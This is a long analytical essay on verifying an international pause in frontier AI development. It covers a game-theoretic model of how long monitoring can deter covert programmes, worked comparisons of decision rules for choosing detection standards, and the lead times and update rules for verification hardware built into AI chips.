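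Monitoring produces evidence of a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this equal to p* gives the deterrence bound, the least monitoring that makes compliance worthwhile:

m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

At the start of the pause, this comes to 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. The monitoring can be that slow because it needs to provide only a 32% chance of exposure within the year.

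Each government will also refuse to spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. That gain is C − R, or 1.5. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 units for each finding a month, so the participation bound is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is possible only while the monitoring needed for deterrence costs no more than this:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Will both pay for it? |
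|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The two bounds meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to either government. The gap between the two countries' declared models is the same as on the first day, so an observer watching only that gap would see no reason for the agreement to fail.

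### What moves the date

Cheaper monitoring makes the largest difference. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could be sustained until month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could catch up. If it cost twice as much, the two governments would never sign. Slow reactions also shorten cooperation, which can be sustained only until month 10.9 if a government needs two months to restart its research after a finding.

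Doubling computing power every three months instead of six also brings the date forward to month 10.9. The response window shrinks only because chips accumulate, and Gan takes their growth as given. If the agreement froze the number of chips as well as the models, the window would stop shrinking. This supports the variant of Plan A that limits chips, as long as inspectors could enforce the limit.

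Takeoff speed, by contrast, hardly matters. Doubling the length of an unrestricted takeoff from 18 months to 36 moves the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. But this result follows partly from Gan's assumption that the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the same in both cases. Someone who thinks takeoff speed determines how long a six-month lag takes to close would not accept that assumption.

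An agreement could also last longer if it required both countries to do the same amount of safety research. Gan estimates that this could raise the value of compliance from 2.5 to 2.6, enough to extend cooperation to month 25.5. A safer pause is worth more to both sides, so they are less tempted to cheat and willing to pay for more monitoring.

The date comes sooner when the countries are more alike. In the main example, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, which fades as it catches up. A follower that relied more on its own research would slow down less, and if diffusion supplied only 41%, the agreement would last until month 2.5. A follower with as many chips as the leader and no need for diffusion would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could start at Gan's baseline cost, but one could at half that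 cost.

The 81% is an output of Gan's calibration, and nobody has measured it. This is a serious gap because a country that has learned to do its own frontier research may look much the same from outside as one that mostly copies.

A stronger leader can make a deal harder to sustain. Gan's main example gives each country half the control over AI's future if the race resumes. If the leader instead expected 60%, the follower would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to break it, and cooperation would end at month 2.9. A longer lead would also give the leader more time to respond, which would help sustain cooperation, but the model does not link the length of the lead to the leader's expected share of control.

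### What counts as decisive

In Gan's model, a successful breakout is worth T = 3.2, only 28% more than complying. With a 12-month window, the two governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout worth up to about 3.9. If T were 10 and the other payoffs stayed the same, they would need a window of 32 months, and if T were 100, they would need more than six years. On these numbers, a voluntary agreement is possible only if the would-be violator doubts that a secret lead would be decisive.

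Gan builds the payoffs from a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling AI's future, after allowing for costs and the risk of catastrophe. A country that complies still expects half of that control. If control were worth 100 instead of 4, T would rise to 80, but C would also rise to 45.7 and R to 29.8. The threshold would be 68%, and no value of control could push it above 70%. The governments would also pay for more than ten times as much monitoring, so the agreement could still work.

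A bigger prize need not ruin the agreement if half of it is worth about half as much as the whole, which better describes the situation of a government that wants AI mainly for wealth or medicine. But it does ruin the agreement if a government wants to be beyond any rival's reach, because two states cannot share domination.

The model also counts a breakout as successful as soon as the follower overtakes the paused leader, which may be too early. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower gets ahead, but after restarting, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only the first country to reach that point wins, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. Gan's result therefore applies to cases where a temporary lead is useful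 in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to disable the leader's data centres.

Between equals, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead immediately, so Gan changes the definition to how far ahead the cheat must get, measured in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. Cooperation can last until month 5.7 if the cheat needs a nine-month lead, until month 12.4 if it needs a twelve-month lead, and until month 22.8 if it must complete the entire 18-month takeoff.

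The leader can also cheat, and Gan's main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that time shrinks as chips accumulate, and a 12-month advance by the leader is decisive, the agreement again ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

### Deterring cheating and preventing it

A system that deters cheating may be bad at stopping it if someone tries. At the start of Gan's pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter the follower would still give a secret programme a 68% chance of success. The follower complies because a 32% chance of failure is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. In 1959 Christian Herter would probably have considered this a reasonable level of deterrence, while John McCone would have strongly objected.

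Someone who wants to prevent a breakout might allow it no more than a 5% chance of success. With a 12-month window, that requires ln(20)/12, or about 0.25, findings a month, which is eight times as much monitoring as deterrence requires. It would cost each government 6.7 units to protect a gain of 1.5. Governments would pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, which leaves a secret programme with a 51% chance of success. By month 18, when the window is down to 7.1 months, the same spending leaves it with a 67% chance. Monitoring would have to become 78% cheaper for governments to pay for the 5% standard even on the first day.

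These figures are the chances of success if somebody cheats. If there is only a 10% chance that the rival cheats despite the monitoring, the overall chance of a breakout is about 5%, using the first day's figures. A government that accepts that risk does not need the stricter standard.

But the 10% is hard to estimate. A rival that cheats despite a 49% chance of exposure probably thinks a breakout is worth more than 3.9. If it is right, that breakout would also do its victim the most harm. Neither of Gan's two bounds includes the victim's payoff when the rival cheats undetected, because nobody cheats in the equilibrium. A government that fears domination would therefore want some protection in case the model is wrong about its rival. It might still sign, since an open race could also end in domination, but it would ask for more monitoring than deterrence requires.

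### Weak points in the model

Gan acknowledges choosing the payoffs without evidence to guide the values of survival and control, so the dates illustrate how the clock can run and are not forecasts. The threat to restart is also believable only if the payoffs make racing better than staying paused for a leader that discovers a covert project. With Gan's payoffs, the leader gets 1 by racing and 0.6 by staying paused, so it races. If it thought a race between two countries had more than a 53% chance of ending in catastrophe, instead of Gan's 40%, staying paused would be better and the threat would not be believable.

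In Gan's simulation of a takeoff, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The threat to race is not believable at that level of risk, so no amount of monitoring deters anyone for the first six months. Safety research then makes a race survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If Gan instead assumes a much safer takeoff, racing carries a 28% risk and the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1. An agreement enforced by the threat of a race therefore works only if governments think racing is dangerous enough to make the pause worthwhile, but not so dangerous that the threat is unbelievable. The MIRI draft avoids this difficulty by relying on the threat to attack the covert project instead of racing it.

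In the model, every finding of cheating is true, but real monitoring produces false alarms. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) recount in *Inspection games in arms control* that, after 1968, work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty forced designers of inspection games to take measurement errors seriously. In Avenhaus's version with false alarms, honest states sometimes suffer too, which makes honesty less attractive and raises the level of detection needed to deter cheating.

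If Gan's example includes a 10% chance that a false finding ends the pause and restarts the race, complying is worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, the deterrence threshold rises from 32% to 39%, and each government will pay for only 0.05 findings a month. The shortest workable window lengthens from 6.9 months to 9.8, so cooperation would end at about month 8. Governments could reduce the damage by investigating before they react, though that uses up some of the window. They should not simply demand clearer evidence, since O'Neill showed that a verification system can deter better and produce fewer false alarms even though its evidence is more ambiguous. This can happen because, if good monitoring makes cheating rare, a suspicious signal is more likely to be innocent.

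The price of 27 covers equipment and staff but not the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn. If the loss from exposing those secrets grows in proportion to monitoring, it has the same effect as a higher price. In Gan's example no agreement can start if the price exceeds 47, so a loss three quarters as large as the cost of the inspections would rule one out.

Gan also considers a single decision to comply or cheat, with no chance to rebuild trust or punish a violator later. Repeated dealings might make cooperation easier. Even if both governments can afford enough monitoring, a race remains possible, because a government that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

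## A worked choice among three detection standards: worst case, expected value and least regret

Gan's model shows how much monitoring would deter a rival whose payoffs are known. A government that does not know whether a secret lead would be decisive must still ask for a specific standard, and which one it asks for may depend on its decision rule. The following example uses invented figures, not estimates, to show how the rules differ.

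### The example

A government can ask for a 50%, 80% or 95% chance of detecting a violation. These standards impose a burden of 2, 8 and 25 units respectively, which covers inspectors, equipment and the secrets the government gives up when the rival inspects in return. The rival tries to cheat with probability 0.2. An undetected violation harms the government by 20 units if the resulting lead is not decisive and by 1,000 if it is. For simplicity, a detected violation does no harm.

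If a standard costs k and detects cheating with probability p, the government's average loss is

k + 0.2 × (1 − p) × H

where H is 20 or 1,000. For the 80% standard, this comes to 8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 8.8 if a lead is not decisive, and 48 if it is.

| Standard | Loss if not decisive | Loss if decisive | Regret if not decisive | Regret if decisive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 102 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
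| 80% | 8.8 | 48 | 4.8 | 13 | 13 |
| 95% | 25.2 | 35 | 21.2 | 0 | 21.2 |

Under the worst-case rule, the government chooses the standard whose largest possible loss is smallest. The largest possible losses under the three standards are 102, 48 and 35, so it chooses the 95% standard.

The expected-value rule averages the two losses under each standard, weighting them by the probability q that a lead would be decisive. The average loss is 4 + 98q for the 50% standard, 8.8 + 39.2q for the 80% standard and 25.2 + 9.8q for the 95% standard. The 50% standard has the lowest average loss when q is below about 8%, the 80% standard from there to about 56%, and the 95% standard above that.

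The third rule, minimax regret, uses the last three columns. Regret is the government's loss minus the loss it would have had with the best choice in hindsight. If a lead turns out to be decisive, the best choice was 95%, with a loss of 35, so a government that chose 50% has a regret of 67. Under this rule, the government picks the standard whose largest regret is smallest, which is 80%.

### Where the rules come from

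Expected value is the oldest of the three ideas. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the worst-case rule in a 1950 book. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recount that another statistician, Leonard Savage, reviewed the book in 1951, objected to its pessimism and suggested the least-regret rule instead.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates his objection to the worst-case rule with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it is not. Someone who follows the rule will throw the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is sound.

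The same thing can happen with verification. Suppose a free test correctly shows, nine times in ten, whether a lead would be decisive. A government could ask for 80% and switch to 95% if the test pointed to a decisive lead. This would cut its largest regret from 13 to 6.4. But under the worst-case rule, it would ignore the test and insist on 95%, because acting on the result would raise its largest loss from 35 to 36.3.

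*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) has a similar result for a planner who knows how well an existing policy works but not how well a new one would. Under the worst-case rule, the planner keeps the existing policy however people vote. A planner who minimises regret will switch if enough voters prefer the new policy.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the worst-case and least-regret rules. According to Savage, the two rules agree when the best achievable result is the same whatever the truth is. The example doesn't meet that condition, because the best achievable loss is 4 in one case and 35 in the other.

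The economist Charles Manski revived interest in regret with a 2004 article on policy choice. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the theoretical work that followed, says most of that work uses a minimax approach, usually applied to regret. Dominitz and Manski argue that researchers often have little credible basis for choosing the probabilities that an expected-value calculation needs. They use the term "dueling certitudes" for competing beliefs that people hold without a credible foundation. But they do not think decision theory shows that any of the three rules is a more intelligent choice than the others.

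In robust decision-making, a method used at the RAND Corporation, analysts test each plan against a wide range of possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. They are less concerned with finding a single best answer. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) recommends the method for problems where the people involved do not know or do not agree on how likely the outcomes are or how actions lead to them.

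An analyst using this method on the example might ask at what probabilities of a decisive lead each standard costs at most 10 units more than the best available. The 50% standard passes if the probability is below about 25%, the 95% standard passes if it is above about 22%, and the 80% standard passes at any probability up to 90%. Governments that disagreed about the probability could still agree that the 80% standard was tolerable over most of the range, though they would also have to agree on the 10-unit limit, which is a judgment.

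### Why disputed probabilities make regret attractive

Suppose the leader and the follower accept every number in the example, but the leader puts the probability of a decisive lead at 3% and the follower puts it at 70%. If both choose by expected value, the leader prefers the 50% standard and the follower prefers the 95% standard. They could average their probabilities, but then they would have to agree on how much weight to give each government's estimate.

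Savage proposed another rule for groups whose members want the same things but disagree about the facts. Each member uses its own probability to work out how much worse each option is than the one that member thinks best. The group then finds the largest such loss for each option and picks the option where it is smallest.

| Standard | Leader's expected sacrifice (q = 3%) | Follower's expected sacrifice (q = 70%) |
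|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40.5 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 18.6 | 0 |

With the 80% standard, neither government thinks it is giving up more than 4.2 units, and neither has had to change its mind about whether a lead would be decisive. Even if the leader were certain that it would not be and the follower were certain that it would, the choice would still be 80%, and the largest sacrifice would be 13 units.

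Savage thought groups might accept such a compromise when the largest sacrifice was small, but he also called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic". Only the most extreme opinions affect the result, however few people hold them. This matters little between two governments, but on a panel of experts, one person with an unusual view could move the standard.

His most useful example for negotiators concerns two men, Peter and Paul, who must place a joint bet on an election. Peter is sure that 55% of voters chose yes, and Paul is equally sure that 55% chose no. They can examine 1,001 ballots before betting. Although they disagree about the result, they agree to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample, because each thinks there is only about a 0.08% chance that the sample will mislead them.

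Governments might likewise accept a rule for interpreting future evidence about AI because each expects the evidence to prove it right. Savage also saw the weakness of this arrangement, which is that once Peter and Paul have counted the sample, one of them will probably wish he could break the contract.

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend least regret for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. After a decisive breakout, a president who had chosen the 80% standard could say that the strictest standard would have saved only 13 units on average. That might not satisfy many people, because the actual loss would be 1,000.

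Minimising regret can involve an implicit assumption about probabilities. If the only choices were the 50% and 95% standards, their largest regrets would be 67 and 21.2, so the government would choose 95%. With two options and two possible states of the world, minimising regret always gives the same choice as assuming that the states are equally likely. But the 50% standard has the better expected value for anyone who thinks a decisive lead is less than 24% likely. A leader who puts that probability at 3% could fairly object that the rule had replaced that estimate with a probability of 50%.

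### Adding "no agreement" to the list

The example leaves out the possibility of signing nothing. Suppose that having no agreement would gain the government 60 units if a lead is not decisive, because its companies could train whatever they liked, and would cost it 500 if a lead is decisive. The best result when a lead is not decisive is now a gain of 60, so every standard looks worse in that case:

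| Option | Regret if not decisive | Regret if decisive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 465 | 465 |
| 50% | 64 | 67 | 67 |
| 80% | 68.8 | 13 | 68.8 |
| 95% | 85.2 | 0 | 85.2 |

The government now chooses 50% instead of 80%, although it has rejected the new option and the three standards are unchanged. Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and compares the switch to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken.

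If the government went by expected value, it would now prefer no agreement when the probability of a decisive lead was below about 13%, and the 80% standard when it was between there and 56%. The 50% standard minimises regret, even though it is not the best choice by expected value at any probability.

Savage thought this behaviour less strange in a group, where a committee about to buy chicken might well settle on duck after hearing that goose was available. It is still a serious weakness for negotiators, because a delegation that wanted looser inspections could get them by insisting that everyone consider a tempting alternative that nobody was going to choose. Under the worst-case and expected-value rules, a new option changes the choice only if it is itself the best.

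"No agreement" belongs on the list of options while governments are deciding whether to negotiate at all. Once both have committed to a treaty, it is less clear that they should compare each standard with what they could gain from an unrestricted race.

### Agreeing on how bad the worst case is

The governments do not need to agree on the probability of a decisive lead to use regret, but they do need to agree on the damage it could do. The table shows what happens to the original three-standard example if the 1,000 units become some other figure:

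| Loss from an undetected decisive violation | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 to 180 | 80% | 50% |
| 180 to about 570 | 80% | 80% |
| About 570 to 1,270 | 95% | 80% |
| Above 1,270 | 95% | 95% |

Minimising regret gives a more moderate standard than the worst-case rule only in two bands, and the example's figure of 1,000 units happens to fall in one of them. Scher and colleagues, who fear that a covert project could end in human extinction, would put the figure far above 1,270, where minimising regret leads to the strictest standard on the list. Someone who agreed with Fearon that nuclear weapons limit what a lead in AI can achieve might put it at 150, which would lead to the loosest standard.

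Adding outcomes between the two extremes would not change the answer, because in this example regret is always largest at one end of the range. A negotiator who gets a worse possibility accepted as realistic can therefore change the answer without showing that the possibility is likely. Dominitz and Manski warn against considering too few possibilities, which assumes knowledge people do not have, and against considering too many, which discards credible information. They admit that "credible" and "realistic" are hard to define.

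Climate economists have applied these rules to a problem with similar disputes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, finds that the worst-case rule is often too conservative and that the least-regret rule is less so. But minimising regret can still mean acting more cautiously. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares candidate policies across 100 versions of such a model and selects the one whose largest regret is smallest, which leads to faster emissions cuts.

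### When the two governments have different losses

Savage's group rule assumes that everyone values the outcomes in the same way, but two rival states do not. A leader may have more valuable secrets in its data centres, so suppose that its losses from inspections are six times those in the original example, or 12, 48 and 150 units. Its largest regrets under the three standards are then 24, 34.8 and 136.2, so it chooses the 50% standard. The follower still chooses 80% if its losses from inspections have not changed.

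The rule does not settle whose choice should prevail. The governments also cannot add up or compare their regrets unless a unit means the same to both. If it did, they might be able to make a deal. *Producing Policy Recommendations* suggests reading the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. Moving from 50% to 80% would raise the leader's largest regret by 10.8 units and cut the follower's by 54, so the follower could offer the leader something in return, such as a trade concession, and still benefit.

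### When the standard changes how often the rival cheats

The example has so far assumed a 0.2 probability of cheating under every standard. This is its least realistic assumption, because discouraging cheating is one of the main reasons to inspect. Suppose the rival cheats with probability 0.4 under the 50% standard, 0.2 under the 80% standard and 0.05 under the 95% standard. The largest regrets become 174.5, 20.5 and about 19, so the government now narrowly prefers the 95% standard.

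With a sharp deterrence threshold, as in the "agreement clock" model, the government may be able to choose a standard without settling whether a lead would be decisive. If the threshold is 70%, the rival always cheats under the 50% standard and never under the other two. The loss is then 8 units under the 80% standard and 25 under the 95% standard, whether or not a lead would be decisive. Under the 50% standard, the loss is 12 if a lead wouldn't be decisive and 502 if it would. The worst-case, expected-value and least-regret rules therefore all select the 80% standard. But to know the threshold, the government still has to guess how much the rival thinks it could gain.

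Weissenberger, who worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, modelled this problem with three types of rival. One always complies, one always cheats, and one cheats unless the chance of detection deters it. The inspector does not know which it faces. If the deterrable type is likely enough, the inspector should choose the design that deters it with the fewest false alarms. Otherwise the inspector should give up on deterrence and treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, much like the 0.2 in the example.

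Sometimes the inspector should not bother with monitoring. If the rival is either compliant or deterrable, monitoring strong enough to deter is better than none only when

P(deterrable) > false-alarm rate × (cost of a false accusation ÷ cost of an undetected violation)

Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10% and a false accusation does 10 units of harm. If an undetected violation does 20 units of harm, monitoring is worthwhile when there is more than a 5% chance that it would deter the rival from cheating. If the violation does 1,000 units of harm, that threshold falls to 0.1%. A government that believes leads can be decisive should therefore monitor even a rival it almost completely trusts.

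### Uses in defence and arms control

Weissenberger's analysis uses expected value, with probabilities for the types of rival. In the same year, his colleagues Strait and Edmunds (1991) came closer to a worst-case rule in *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Verification Regimes*. They draw a network of the steps a cheat would need to make, assemble and deploy a forbidden weapon, with the chance of completing each step unnoticed. They then judge the inspection system by the route least likely to be detected.

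In the example, a cheat can make the components by one method with a 90% chance of escaping notice or by another with an 80% chance. The cheat's best route uses the first method, followed by a 70% chance of assembling the weapon unnoticed and a 90% chance of deploying it. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 56.7%. Monitoring the second method more closely would not lower this chance, because the cheat would not use that method.

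The same reasoning counts against mixing two of the standards in the three-standard example. A government that applied the 95% standard at a random 28% of sites and the 80% standard at the rest would reduce its largest regret from 13 to 9.4, but only if the rival could not tell which sites were which. A rival that could tell would cheat at a site with the weaker standard, so the effective standard would be 80%.

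Where experts disagree about the chances of detection, Strait and Edmunds want analysts to run separate evaluations, and to show leaders the disagreement if the results differ a lot and further study cannot settle it. This approach resembles robust decision-making, which RAND later applied to military planning. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, used it to examine what mix of munitions the United States should buy. They present it as a way to find the futures in which a plan fails and to design plans that can change over time.

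*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies minimax regret to training AI systems, a technical use unrelated to treaties. The method chooses a system's behaviour to limit its regret when an adversary picks the hardest training environments.

Nelson's *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2018) gives a broader reason to doubt expected-value calculations in treaty talks. Intelligence agencies give negotiators probabilities, but often with so little confidence that treating them as known leads to bad agreements. Nelson also doubts worst-case thinking, which she regards as a mental shortcut people use when they lack information. It does not reliably lead to tougher demands. In her account, the horror of nuclear war led Eisenhower to favour cutting American weapons without waiting for Soviet cuts, although keeping the two arsenals equal might have been more stable.

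Nelson also thinks fixed ceilings and narrow, short agreements are popular partly because they are easy to negotiate, but that they do not last when technology changes. She recommends what the legal scholar Edwin Smith calls "dynamic obligations", which the parties can adjust by consent as circumstances change.

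## Building verification hardware early: which mistakes can be undone

Governments can tighten a verification standard only as fast as they can install the equipment to check compliance. AI chips take years to design and then run for years more, so the chips companies are designing in 2026 may still be doing much of the world's AI work when a treaty first requires evidence of what they have computed. Governments therefore have to decide whether to build verification into chips before they know whether they will need it.

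### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed proposal appears in three linked reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor". The whole device is called a flexHEG.

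Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check it and sign statements about it with a secret key. Many of these processors could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or the code. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a tamper-detection system erases the key and could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. The design would be public, so that any government could search it for hidden flaws.

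Under a verification-based agreement, the devices would only supply evidence, and governments would decide how to respond to a violation. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the guarantee processor would also block forbidden computations, such as an unapproved training run above a cap. Changing the rules would require new firmware (the low-level software that controls the device), digitally signed by several governments. Each device would need an update, perhaps every three months, and would stop working if it missed one.

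Such a device can't detect how people use its output. For example, a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues also expect that early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules.

### Detecting a violation or blocking it

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine which kind of agreement would last longer. In their model, one of two rivals breaks the agreement, the other finds out, and they race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side and losing the race is worth nothing. Let W be the value of winning, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the first violator's chance of winning if it does not. Complying is the better choice as long as

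W × (1 − d) × p < 1

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement holds unless cheating first gives a state more than a 74% chance of winning (p). Aarne and Petrie think detection would probably be quick enough to prevent that. But quick detection can only lower p to about 50%, because it only restores an even race. With d still at 10%, no detection system can sustain the agreement once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as complying.

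A decisive strategic advantage might easily be worth more than that. It would also raise p if a brief violation were enough to win before the other side could respond. Aarne and Petrie conclude that if major states believed this, agreements that rest on detection alone "would become unstable and dangerous".

Limits built into chips might still block forbidden work after a government decided to break the agreement. The government could tamper with its chips one at a time or manufacture new ones without the limits, but either would probably take long enough for its rival to react. The limits would therefore lengthen the response window as well as help inspectors act within it.

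Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. If the devices reported almost continuously, a violator would have to win within hours, which seemed implausible to them in 2025. Built-in limits can also fail on one side only, since a state that secretly found a firmware flaw might free all its own chips at once while its rival's stayed locked.

Faulty or sabotaged devices are another danger. One suggested safeguard is to exhaustively test about one in a thousand finished devices. Testers would then have a 63% chance of sampling at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 10% chance if there were 100. This offers some protection against large-scale cheating but little against the theft of a powerful model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

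The claim that nobody could win within hours may become less secure as data centres grow. If one state owned half of the 100 million research chips in the Plan A scenario, those chips could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 83 minutes. Spreading a single training run over that many chips is not practical today, and the state would still be far from winning once it had trained a model. But the case for built-in limits is strongest for these large legal stocks of chips, which Davidson calls "dry tinder", because a government could suddenly use them for forbidden research.

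The limits would constrain a covert project much less, since its chips might have no guarantee processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that controls on known chips can keep working as the computing power needed for a violation falls, while the search for hidden sites becomes intractable. The paper cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to their corporate owners, but its survey of large data centres located only 15% of the total.

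### How long the equipment takes

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 depended on equipment that let American inspectors check missiles leaving a Soviet facility. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), notes that work on this equipment began years before the treaty. Verification features are harder to add late to AI chips than to missile factories. According to DARPA's *Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon*, a programme of the American military research agency, adding security to a chip after the design is finished is nearly impossible.

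Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add verification hardware to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) similarly estimates that the technical work on hardened chips would take 18 months to four years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds four years for enough of those chips to come into use.

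Methods that rely on people are much quicker to set up. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work could give some assurance with relatively little preparation.

| What governments would need | Estimated lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
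| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Tamper-evident enclosures for existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| FlexHEGs by retrofit or firmware update, if integration is easy | 2 to 4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| FlexHEGs built into new chips, until these replace older ones | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Hardened on-chip security, developed and widely deployed | 5.5 to 8 years | Ansari |

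The "several months" estimate is doubtful because it refers to devices with a single narrow purpose, such as recording network traffic, and Harack and colleagues admit that many questions remain about the cost and time of installing such a system at scale. They expect verified rules for data-centre computing to take a few years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think a cheating party could probably get around devices on or outside the chip until research has advanced a good deal.

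If manufacturers began work in January 2027, chips with built-in flexHEGs would displace older chips between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034. The pause in the Plan A scenario begins in about 2030. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the stock of Nvidia computing power doubles every ten months. At that rate, if nobody retired the older chips, they would still supply 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. Inspectors would have to monitor them by other means. Even 4% is well above 1.4%, Plan A's highest estimate of the share of world computing power that China could hide.

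In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues deal with the delay by allowing retrofitted devices, including some that could disable chips remotely. Their fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check, which needs no new technology but stops whatever work those chips were doing.

### Mistakes that last

A standard that is too lax does no lasting harm if governments tighten it before a rival exploits it. Once a covert project gains a decisive lead, tightening no longer helps, because the loser can't make the winner accept any terms. A follower could also lose its bargaining power gradually. Aarne and Petrie consider a deal in which the leader may keep advancing if it promises not to build particular weapons, such as defences that would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. By the time somebody invents a dangerous weapon that the deal doesn't name, the follower may be too weak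 to bargain.

A standard that is too strict can begin to do lasting harm on the first day by exposing secrets, though usually in smaller amounts. Harack and colleagues point out that operators cannot wipe a human assessor's memory after an inspection as they can a computer's. They consider making assessors live and work in isolated facilities for years afterwards, but judge this unworkable in most cases. Some secrets lose their value quickly. The training methods behind a 2026 model, for example, may be worth little by 2029. The weak points of a military computing site could matter for much longer, and fear of exposing them drives the cycle of suspicion that Daley describes.

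Governments can also lose the agreement by demanding too much. They can sometimes recover it, but this can take decades. After the partial test ban of 1963, a comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force.

A strict standard creates powers that may remain after the reason for them has gone. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could hinder innovation and centralise information and power. Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist any system that lets a few producers, especially the United States, disable their computers from abroad. Requiring several major states to approve each rule would make abuse harder, but would also make bad rules harder to repeal.

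The procedure for updating flexHEG rules would determine which mistakes governments could correct. If the firmware expires and every approving state must sign the next version, one refusal locks everyone's chips, the strictest possible outcome. If a single signature can extend the current version, disagreement preserves the current rules, whether they are too lax or too strict. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", under which rules can only become looser. This would protect users from new demands, but governments that started with a lax rule could never tighten it. A ratchet might suit governments that wanted to start with tight restrictions just after a major AI accident.

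### Option value and precaution

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed how irreversibility should affect a decision when better information is expected. Suppose that felling a forest would earn 10 units, while preserving it is worth either 0 or 18 with equal probability. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so an owner who must make a final choice today should fell the trees. An owner who will learn the forest's true value next year should wait, and fell them only if the value turns out to be 0. Ignoring the cost of delay, waiting is worth 14 on average, 4 more than felling today. This difference is the option value of keeping the choice open.

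The precautionary principle also concerns irreversible harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle therefore favours acting before the uncertainty is resolved, whereas option value is often a reason to wait.

The precautionary principle and option value agree when governments can undo the precaution. A device that they can install now and leave idle helps protect them against a breakout and keeps their choices open. The two ideas conflict when the precaution is irreversible. Suppose a breakout might be decisive, and a government could open its military data centres to a rival's inspectors next month in return for the same access. The precautionary principle supports the exchange. Option value is a reason to wait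 if a test due in a year would show whether such inspections are necessary. But a breakout during that year would also be irreversible, so the government has to compare the likely damage from each mistake and the time it would take to change course.

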